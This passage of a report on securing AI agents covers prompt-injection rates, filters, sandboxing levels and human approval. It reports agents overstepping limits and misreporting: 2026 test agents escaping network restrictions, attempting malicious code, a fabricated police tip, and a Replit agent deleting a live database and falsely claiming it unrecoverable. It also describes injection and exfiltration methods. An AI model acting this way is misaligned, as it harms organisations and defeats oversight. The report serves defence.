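| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models came first, so an outside replication would be useful. However, it tested its models without their extra safeguards, while the others may have had some. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, which tends to make any model look safer than it would against an attacker who adapts to it. OpenAI has since said that its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

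Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their attempts, and their success rate varied with the type of work. In web browsing, professional testers got ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 3.7% against Opus 5. VentureBeat noted that other developers did not break down their rates by type of work as the Opus 4.8 card did. Buyers who see a single figure should ask whether it comes from coding, browsing or something else.

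With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no browsing attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution, but also cited OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but by the usual 95% standard it rules out only a true success rate above roughly 2% of scenarios, and it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

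### From one attempt to a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic described a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, an attempt has a 0.99 chance of failing, and 100 in a row have a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of all failing, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 14% after 15 attempts and 87% after 200.

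Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next, as with rolls of a die. Published tests that give both the rate per attempt and the rate over many attempts let us check whether attempts are independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's July card. The Opus 5 rows show results without extra safeguards.

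| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed set of attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, fixed set of attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
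| Opus 5, web browsing | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |

The measured 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the result of the 1% calculation by coincidence. The table also shows how much a rate depends on the test. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the public competition and 4.7% here, where every attack was very strong.

The formula overstates the risk in every row because successful attacks are concentrated in particular scenarios. When Opus 5 operated a computer, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. In browsing, the successes fell in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

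Suppose one company in ten has a set-up that fails in 10% of attack attempts, and the other nine never fail. The average failure rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each company, the vulnerable one has almost certainly suffered a successful attack and the rest are still safe, so about 10% of companies are affected. If every company's set-up failed 1% of the time, 63% would be. A company can't tell from the average which group it is in, so it has to test its own agent with its own mailbox and tools.

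The formula can also understate the risk if the attacker learns from failed attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in the competition rose in proportion to attempts throughout, so participants neither ran out of ideas nor got much better. An attacker who focuses on one target and sees how it responds might improve more, as the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* did.

A hundred fake invoices to a company that receives 300 a month would probably attract attention. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to perfect an attack. But a fraudster could more easily send one fake invoice to each of a hundred companies. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, he can expect one to succeed, and each company sees only one odd invoice.

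### Filters, blocklists and products that claim to stop injection

The Five Eyes guidance recommends prompt injection filters, along with checking and cleaning everything the agent takes in. David C, whose agency co-wrote that guidance, warns against blocking "known bad" content, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword it in infinitely many ways. He also advises being wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and preferring suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

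The Five Eyes guidance and David C disagree less than they seem to. The guidance says only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks, and it asks for several overlapping layers. It recommends deny lists alongside hard limits on what agents may do, whereas David C is writing about lists of suspicious phrases. A rule that the invoice agent must never change bank details works however the attacker words the request. Still, an allowlist of the few actions the agent needs is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since nobody can think of every harmful action in advance.

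The evidence supports using filters as one layer of protection. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tried, but still judged filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. In Anthropic's coding tests, filters that inspect incoming text cut the success rate of attacks from 7.0% to 2.1% against Opus 4.8, and from 0.56% to 0.18% against Opus 5. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer, the rate fell only from 7.1% to 5.1%.

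Adding layers of defense helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model follows 1% of attacks and a filter catches 95% of them. If the two fail independently, 0.05% of attacks get through, and an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% without the filter. If the wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter, the filter adds almost nothing. Anthropic designed its browser safeguards to fail independently, with one layer checking incoming text and the other checking outgoing actions. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got past the model and the filters together, even with several filters in place. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

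Filters also block honest messages. A supplier that has changed banks will ask the company to update its records, and a fraudster will send the same request, so a filter strict enough to catch the fraud will often block the supplier too. The company should ask a vendor how many genuine invoices its filter holds back, how many attacks it catches, how many attempts the testers had, and whether they knew how the filter worked.

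### Giving the agent less to leak

Data minimisation means giving an agent only the data its task needs. For personal data, it is also a legal duty under EU and UK data protection law. An agent cannot leak a record it never received, so minimisation protects the withheld data against every attack on the agent, including unknown ones.

The invoice agent can check an account number without seeing the one in the supplier's record. It passes the number printed on the invoice to ordinary software, which checks whether the two match. Prices can be checked the same way. The company can also give the agent one order at a time rather than the whole supplier list, so that a successful injection exposes one price instead of several hundred.

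Splitting the agent into two models does not by itself protect sensitive data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even if a model has no tools, its output can still include any sensitive data it has received. If the model that reads a stranger's email also has the user's private correspondence, text hidden in the email can make it include some of that correspondence in a drafted reply.

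Redaction removes or masks sensitive details in material the agent does need. Before the model reads old emails, software might replace account numbers with placeholders such as "account 1" and delete any passwords. Deleting passwords matters because thieves look for them, as the Salesloft Drift attacker did in customers' records. If software later turns a placeholder back into the real number, it should do so only in the payment form. Otherwise a manipulated model could write "account 1" in an email, and the software would fill in the number. Automatic redaction misses some sensitive details, particularly in scanned documents and free text.

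Data loss prevention inspects outgoing emails, files and web requests, and blocks those that appear to contain confidential information, such as a series of account numbers. The Five Eyes guidance recommends tuning these controls specifically to agents. Tuning is easier when the agent has a narrow job. For example, almost any attachment or long message from the invoice agent would be unusual, whatever it contained.

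A program that searches for patterns can miss disguised data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention information hidden in invisible characters, which even a careful person reading the draft would overlook. If the invoice agent has to write to suppliers, the company can give it fixed templates instead of letting it write free text. The model then chooses only the type of message, such as a request for a missing order number, and the software fills in the invoice number and the supplier's address from the company's own records.

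## How strong should the sandbox be?

A sandbox is strong enough if the company could accept anything the agent might do inside it. For the invoice agent, that probably means its own virtual machine, with network access limited to three or four destinations. The NCSC gave detailed advice on this choice in August 2026, after AI agents under test had acted against real organisations that summer. In at least two of those cases, the test machines were already on the open internet, so the agents did not have to break out of anything.

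### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox limits the software that carries out the model's requests, so the limits hold whether or not the model has followed hidden text on an invoice. Heaton lists the boundaries that the NCSC wants designers to consider: the place where the code runs, the network, the machine itself, the agent's credentials and the data open to it. For the invoice agent, the sandbox would work like this:

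- Files: the agent can open the folder with today's invoices but not the payroll folder on the same computer.
- Processes, meaning running programs: it can start the program that extracts text from a PDF, but it cannot install new software or look into the browser where the clerk has logged in to the bank.
- Network: it can contact the mail provider but not a website named in an invoice.
- Neighbouring systems: it cannot reach the office's file server or other computers, some of which may trust any machine on the same network.

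### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, allocate memory and send data over the network. The main types of sandbox differ in whether the agent shares a kernel, or a whole machine, with other programs.

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel. If that kernel has a flaw, or if someone gave the container more rights than it needs, the program may escape and reach everything else on the computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, which offers fewer points of attack than a kernel does. With separate hardware, the agent has a physical computer to itself.

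| Sandbox | What the agent shares with other programs | What has to fail before it gets out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel or the container's settings | Starts in about a second, needs little extra memory |
| Virtual machine | The physical computer | The hypervisor or its settings | Needs its own memory, and a full one can take a minute to start |
| Separate hardware | Nothing on the computer | The network or accounts that link it to other systems | A computer to buy, update and repair |

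NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for coding agents, so that the sandbox does not share a kernel with the host. Its examples include microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that start in a fraction of a second, so the stronger isolation no longer slows agents down much.

A container's strength depends heavily on who sets it up. Quinn reports in *Can AI Agents Escape Their Sandboxes?* that frontier models can reliably exploit common container misconfigurations, and that smaller models may soon catch up. A specialist can avoid those mistakes, but a company without one is probably safer with a virtual machine, because a single careless setting is less likely to expose the whole computer.

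Running an agent on separate hardware does not isolate it from systems that the hardware can connect to. If the company puts the invoice agent on a spare laptop and joins it to the office Wi-Fi, the agent may be able to reach the file server, whereas it could not from a container with no network access.

People who don't write software use a sandbox whenever they open a chatbot in a browser, because browsers keep websites away from the rest of the computer. The *AI execution sandboxing practical guide* rates the browser as strong isolation for no effort, and a virtual machine on the user's own computer as strong isolation for medium effort. These ratings apply only to the computer. The browser does not protect a mailbox that the user connects to the chatbot.

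### The NCSC's two scales

According to Turner, the NCSC said that AI agents should always operate in sandboxes that control which local and network resources they can communicate with. Professional Security also reports the advice as "always", while Infosecurity Magazine ties the advice on robust sandboxes to higher-risk deployments. The difference matters to a company with a low-risk agent, such as one that only sorts meeting notes. Two accounts support the stricter reading, and a basic container costs so little that such a company has little reason to look for an exemption.

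The NCSC grades network access in four levels, which Heaton sets out one by one. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Where hidden text on an invoice could make the agent connect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Any address, including the fraudster's own server |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | The mail provider, the supplier database, the payment software and the model's service |
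| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | The model's service, so other software has to fetch the invoices |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs inside the sandbox | Nowhere |

At level 3 the agent still sends each invoice outside the company, to the model's developer, for processing. Only level 4 avoids that.

The second scale, for compute isolation, also has four levels. At the lowest, the agent runs alongside the company's other programs with no isolation. At the highest, it runs on dedicated hardware separated from them. The steps in between are usually containers and virtual machines.

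An agent's isolation and network access need to be chosen separately, because strict limits on one do not make up for weak limits on the other. An agent on its own computer with unrestricted internet access can still send out everything it can read. An agent that can contact only the model's service, but runs without isolation on the same computer as the payroll system, can still delete the payroll files.

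Turner reports that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with pre-downloaded tools and information the most robust approach for particularly high-risk activities. The NCSC also warns that agents may discover and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it encourages several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings.

It also advised organisations to separate three things where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine: the place where the agent's actions run, the supporting infrastructure, and the service that runs the model. For example, if the proxy that holds the invoice agent's bank token ran on the same machine as the agent, the agent would be on the same machine as the token if it got out of its container. Running the proxy on a separate machine would keep the token out of reach.

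### Denial by default, allowlists and proxies

The NCSC recommends denying network access by default where possible and permitting only the connections a task requires. A list of forbidden sites would not block an address that a fraudster had just registered.

A connection attempt by the invoice agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent's software tries to contact an address.
2. A firewall or proxy outside the sandbox compares the address with the list. It has to be outside, or a manipulated agent might be able to edit the list.
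3. If the address is on the list, the connection goes ahead. If not, the firewall refuses it and records the attempt.

A simple allowlist permits or blocks whole services. Thousands of a mail provider's customers may share one server address, so permission to contact it can cover both the company's mailbox and one that a fraudster opened last week. A service-aware proxy can be more precise because it interprets individual requests. It could let the agent fetch messages from the invoice mailbox and refuse anything else, including a login to another account.

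The NCSC suggests such proxies where an agent needs internet access and an allowlist does not give enough control. The proxy can hold any communication outside the agreed limits until a person approves it. For example, if a supplier emails a download link instead of attaching the invoice, the proxy would show the clerk the link's address and the email it came from, and she would approve or refuse that one download.

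Even a download can be worth stopping because, as Heaton points out, simply requesting a page can trigger a confirmation or a password reset at the other end. The address can also carry data out. NVIDIA wants approval every time, and calls it inadequate to approve a connection once and let the agent repeat it freely. Approving ten download links a month is no burden for the clerk, but a coding agent that fetches dozens of software components a day would need a well-chosen allowlist, because few people would read that many approval requests carefully.

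### Where the invoice agent belongs

Level 2 is the right network level for the invoice agent if it fetches its own mail and drafts its own payments. It needs to reach only the mail provider, the supplier database, the payment software and the model's service. Level 1 would only add risk. Level 4 would require the company to run a language model on its own hardware, but many of the strongest models are available only as online services. The company would also have to test from scratch how well the local model resists hidden instructions.

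With the two-model design from the previous section, the model that reads the PDF can run at the stricter level 3, because ordinary software places each invoice in the model's sandbox and collects the order number, amount and account number. Text from strangers then never enters a sandbox that can reach the supplier database or the payment software.

A virtual machine is a sensible choice for isolating compute. The PDF files come from strangers, and a malicious one can attack the program that opens it without influencing the model. A container might be enough, but a virtual machine costs little more for a job of this size. Dedicated hardware would mainly add protection against a flaw in the hypervisor. That is worth paying for if the machine also runs something critical to the company, but hard to justify otherwise.

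The company should also rebuild the virtual machine from a clean copy at regular intervals, perhaps every night. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's life cycle so that code, intellectual property and secrets don't accumulate in it. An invoice agent whose machine had not been cleaned for a year could expose all the invoices from that year. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the open-source assistant OpenClaw in a sandbox to see what it could learn from the information there. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

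A company that rents its agent cannot build these protections itself. It can ask the vendor for the network level, as Heaton suggests, and ask whether each customer's agent runs in its own virtual machine. If hundreds of customers' agents share one kernel, a malicious PDF sent to one customer could put the others at risk.

### The Five Eyes guidance and coding agents

The Five Eyes guidance recommends keeping high-risk agents in separate domains. That is sound, but it leaves operators to decide how separate the domains must be. Operators can use the NCSC's scales to check the separation, including for agents not classed as high-risk.

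Coding agents run commands on a programmer's own computer, so their developers face the same choice. In late 2025, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex described a default in which the operating system limited the agent's changes mostly to the project folder and blocked network access for its commands. That is close to level 3, since the product itself still had to contact OpenAI's model. Anthropic's Claude Code asked the user by default before it edited files or ran most commands, and offered an operating-system sandbox as an option. Developers change these defaults between versions, so a company should check the current settings and lock them centrally if the product allows it.

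Both products relied on the programmer's own operating system, so the agent shared a kernel with everything else on the laptop. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel, which is stricter. It also argues for enforcing limits in the operating system because coding agents run arbitrary code by design. Once an agent starts a program, the agent's own software has little control over what that program does, but the operating system still handles each file the program opens and each connection it makes.

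### What a sandbox cannot stop

A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing the connections it needs for its work. If hidden text made the invoice agent, in its original setup, email a competitor's prices to a fraudster, the message would go through the company's own mail provider, which has to be on the allowlist, so the firewall would allow it as a normal connection.

An approved list of destinations stops an agent from putting data in a request to an attacker's website, which is a common leak route, but it does not help if an approved service can pass data on to outsiders, as email, shared documents and public code repositories all can. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, data could leave through a Microsoft Teams address that the product's own security policy permitted. Heaton therefore overstates the protection when he writes that an approved list closes the leak route for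 agents that only read.

An agent can make harmful changes through approved connections. If it may edit supplier records, it can replace a supplier's bank details without leaving its virtual machine. Permissions have to prevent that, and limiting recipients or requiring fixed templates can prevent harmful emails. A sandbox can make these limits harder to evade by blocking the agent's other routes to the same systems.

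### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or tests, according to Parnes. He counts over 80 by combining the laboratories' reports with other documented cases, though he co-founded a security company and has an interest in the problem looking large. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party. Those affected included Hugging Face, the US State Department, whose online forms were targeted, and an Australian government portal for the Medicare health scheme.

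In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents, Collins reports in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026).

AISI's count is the most useful because it includes the number of runs. The 19 cases that preceded the NCSC's August advice came from 10 of its 122 runs with seven models, so about one run in twelve contained an unsanctioned action. ICAEW notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the 19 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a couple. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but called this the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

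Containment failed differently in the three cases with a known cause:

| Who ran the test | Intended network access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Restricted | The agents got past the restrictions and into Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic | None | A misunderstanding with a testing partner left the machines on the live internet |
| AISI | Open internet | Nobody had restricted where the agents could go |

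Only OpenAI's case was an escape in the usual sense. In Anthropic's tests, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, so attacking what looked like a simulated company may have been exactly what the task called for. The only boundary was a false sentence in the prompt. Heaton concluded that, in the cases he had looked at from the two laboratories, somebody had assumed a boundary existed without anyone validating it.

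AISI's runs show why the NCSC's two scales should be considered separately. The institute used virtual machines, which isolate compute strongly, but its network access was at level 1. Willison was most surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing at all. AISI had already explained in its account that it opened the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do, and that both choices had been common practice in such tests. However, the people who bore the risk, such as the open-source maintainer, had no say in the decision.

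Some critics suspected that the labs had staged the incidents as marketing or to win regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier rejecting this. He thought OpenAI had tried and failed to present its incident as a success, and that it made no sense for companies to set up their own models to fail. The known causes fit his view, since a misunderstanding about an internet connection is an ordinary mistake.

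### How the NCSC responded

The NCSC's first response was a statement by Whitehouse, who warned against relying on detection afterwards and called for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected. Later disclosures support his warning about detection. Parnes cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went unnoticed for 72 days, and writes that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

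The interim advice followed on 20 August, and its measures match the failures fairly closely. Denying access by default would have kept AISI's agents away from the open-source project. Checking the settings would probably have revealed that Anthropic's machines were online. Additional layers of isolation might have stopped OpenAI's agents after they got past the first. The advice also covers a way to stop an agent immediately and cut off its network access. The Australian Signals Directorate's separate publication, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers the setting in which all of these incidents happened.

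### What the incidents mean for an ordinary company

AISI said its results don't reflect everyday use because the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and because it had not restricted their internet access, as an organisation should. The agents were also mostly being tested on their hacking ability, whereas an invoice agent has no reason to look for weaknesses in other people's systems unless hidden text or a badly worded goal gives it one. A company can therefore infer almost nothing about its own agent from the rate of one run in twelve, and nobody has published a comparable rate for office work.

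The incidents are better evidence about the people who set up sandboxes than about the models. Anthropic has specialists, a testing partner and strong reasons to be careful, and its machines were still online when they should not have been. A mid-sized company connecting an agent in a hurry is at least as likely to get a network setting wrong, and that kind of mistake doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

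Escapes like the one at OpenAI do depend on capability, so they may become a greater concern. AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, again with safeguards off, on a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that this does not prove AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, but noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A company that chose a weak container because its agent was not capable enough to escape should reconsider that choice whenever the vendor changes the model.

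Most companies should check the sandbox's network restrictions before choosing between a virtual machine and separate hardware. They can do this without a specialist by running a small program inside the sandbox that tries to connect to a website missing from the allowlist, the office file server, and the computer that holds the agent's credentials. All three attempts should fail and appear in the firewall's records. The company should repeat the test after every update, because one changed setting can reopen a connection without affecting the agent's work.

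## When must a person approve, watch or stop the agent?

A person should approve an action beforehand if a mistake would cause serious harm or be hard to undo, and the agent should have no way to skip that approval. For other actions, people can watch the agent work or check a sample afterwards. Asking for approval too often gives little protection, because people who face a stream of requests tend to approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones.

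### In, on and out of the loop

The NCSC's August advice distinguishes three levels of human involvement, as Turner reports. For the invoice agent, they could look like this:

- Human in the loop: a person approves an action before it happens. The agent drafts a payment, and no money moves until the clerk releases it.
- Human on the loop: a person watches and can intervene. Payments under 100 pounds go out an hour after the agent drafts them unless the clerk objects.
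- Human out of the loop: the agent works without review. It labels emails overnight, and nobody checks the labels.

When a person is on the loop, the agent acts unless that person stops it. If the clerk watching payments is in a meeting, the payment goes out anyway. Watching therefore suits only actions slow enough for someone to react, and the Five Eyes guidance warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. An agent that can delete 10,000 records in three seconds would finish before a person watching the screen could stop it.

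A company can mix the three levels within one agent, as these examples do.

### Which actions need approval

The Five Eyes agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having a person approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it. Their examples of serious errors are system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. They give no thresholds or formula, so each company has to decide how to combine the criteria.

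One way to decide whether a person should approve an action is to compare the cost of the check with the loss it could prevent. Suppose an agent drafts payments and a clerk, who costs the company 20 pounds an hour, spends 30 seconds checking each one. Each check then costs about 17 pence. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, and a wrong payment loses 2,000 pounds that the company cannot recover, the expected loss is 2 pounds per unchecked payment. Checking pays for itself if the clerk catches more than about 8% of the wrong payments. If the agent also labels emails, a wrong label might cost one pound of somebody's time to fix. At the same error rate, the expected loss is a tenth of a penny per email, so checking every label would be a waste.

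The calculation is less reliable for fraud, because a criminal chooses the timing and the amount. It also leaves out the fact that each extra approval request reduces the attention a reviewer can give the others.

The agencies also say that designers or operators should decide when approval is required and never delegate that decision to the agent. Otherwise a manipulated agent could conclude that the fraudster's payment needs no approval. The company can enforce the rule by giving the agent a bank role that can draft payments but not release them.

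Other advice seems to let the agent help decide when to involve a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and the NCSC wants an agent's instructions to state when it should seek approval. This advice is compatible with approval rules if the agent may ask for more approvals than the rules require, but never fewer.

### The Replit database

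In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a service for writing and hosting software. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

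The freeze was only a written instruction to the model. The agent could still change the live database, and no software checked whether Lemkin had agreed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation protects the live data even if the model ignores its instructions, because an agent developing an application no longer has access to that data.

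Instructions can also fail over a long task, because the software around the model may compress earlier text to make room and lose a constraint. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but Lemkin had already repeated his.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar case. A safety researcher had told an open-source agent to ask for confirmation before doing anything. It started deleting her emails anyway and continued after she ordered it to stop.

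### An approval table for the invoice agent

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out a fixed order in which software can apply approval rules. The software first refuses any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person instead of running.

The table applies this to the invoice agent. The amounts are examples.

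| Action | If it goes wrong | Can the company undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and look up its order | Little harm if the agent cannot send data out | Nothing to undo | Runs freely |
| Label an email or flag a mismatch | An invoice waits too long | Yes | Runs freely |
| Draft a payment to a known supplier | No harm until someone releases it | Yes | Runs freely |
| Download an invoice from a link | A malicious file arrives, or data leaks through the address | No | One person |
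| Release a payment of up to 5,000 pounds | The company loses that amount | Only if the bank or recipient returns it | One person |
| Release a larger payment, or the first one after a supplier changes banks | A large loss | Only if the bank or recipient returns it | Two people |
| Change bank details or prices, or add a supplier | Later payments go to the wrong account or for the wrong amount | Yes, if someone notices in time | Forbidden, staff do it themselves |
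| Delete logs or original invoices | The company loses its evidence | Only from a backup | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions | Every other limit may fail | Yes, but perhaps too late | Forbidden |

The table is stricter about deleting logs than the Five Eyes guidance, which asks operators to hold any deletion request until a person has reviewed it. The invoice agent never needs to delete a log, so a person has nothing to review.

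Approval by two people helps only if they judge separately. If each misses 30% of false payments and their mistakes are independent, 9% get past both, but 30% get through if the second person signs because the first one did. In a 2010 review of research on automation, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that teams as well as individuals rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. The second person should therefore check different evidence, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract.

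### Do people read what they approve?

The best-known figures on how often people approve an agent's requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These high rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

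Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests in each tester's coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing requests for approval with an automatic check. But even if people guarding their own systems refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

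Yan's study tested 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the excess actions and spent less than eight seconds on each decision. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests and blocked only 40% of the excess actions. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, Yan counted a 12-dollar travel insurance policy as excess, but a participant may have wanted one.

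An approval request can also give the user too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

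Older research on people who monitor machines supports this. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people over-trust automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for a clerk who releases payments between phone calls. They also found that experts over-trust it too, and that simple practice does not fix the problem.

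Human review works in some settings. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* notes that AISI's report on its summer tests credited human review with helping to limit the damage, and a human maintainer refused the agent's malicious code. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

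Some users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching requires someone who can tell when the agent is going wrong. Anthropic does not expect office workers without a technical background to judge commands, so its product for them relies on a virtual machine.

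### 200 approvals a day

The invoice agent handles 300 invoices a month, or about 14 per working day. If a person had to approve every step, such as opening the message, extracting the text and looking up the supplier, each invoice might need 14 approvals, or about 200 a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take 100 minutes a day. If the clerk approved only the release of each payment, she would need seven minutes a day.

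Thirty seconds is realistic. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports median times of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed. Keeping the clerk alert may be a bigger problem than the lost time. If one false invoice arrives each month, the clerk has to approve about 4,200 harmless requests and still notice the false one.

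A sandbox can reduce the number of requests because the agent works freely within fixed limits and asks only to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this removed 84% of permission requests in its internal use. The same reduction would cut the clerk's approvals from 200 to 32 a day, which would take 16 minutes. However, the figure comes from programmers and doesn't measure how much harm got through. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox is only as good as the sandbox's settings, and that an "always allow" option silently widens what the agent may do.

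The company can also improve what the clerk sees. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 960 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden text leads it to copy raw invoice rows into the attachment. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

With a plain request, participants approved 55% of the unsafe actions. When the screen showed the user's restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 33%. They approved 24% when the display linked the same facts together and stated in one place what the attachment had been built from, though the difference between 33% and 24% is within the study's margin of uncertainty. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

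The evidence on these screens came from a separate recorder, not the agent's own description. Likewise, the clerk's screen should show the invoice, the order and the supplier's record side by side, taken directly from the company's systems. Even with the best display, about a quarter of the unsafe requests got through, so a company should not rely on approval where it can remove the permission instead.

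### A second model as reviewer

The Five Eyes guidance recommends a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. Claude Code has had a reviewer of this kind, called auto mode, as its default on individual and team plans since August 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules let through clearly safe actions, such as reading a file, and can refuse forbidden ones.
2. For other actions, a separate model receives the user's messages and the action that the agent proposes. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, so neither the agent nor hidden text in those files can argue with it.
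3. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and reasons at more length only if it is inclined to block.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person.

Anthropic has published several measurements:

| Test | Result for the model reviewer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
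| 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | Missed 12% at first, 7% after changes |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11%, against 86% for the testers |

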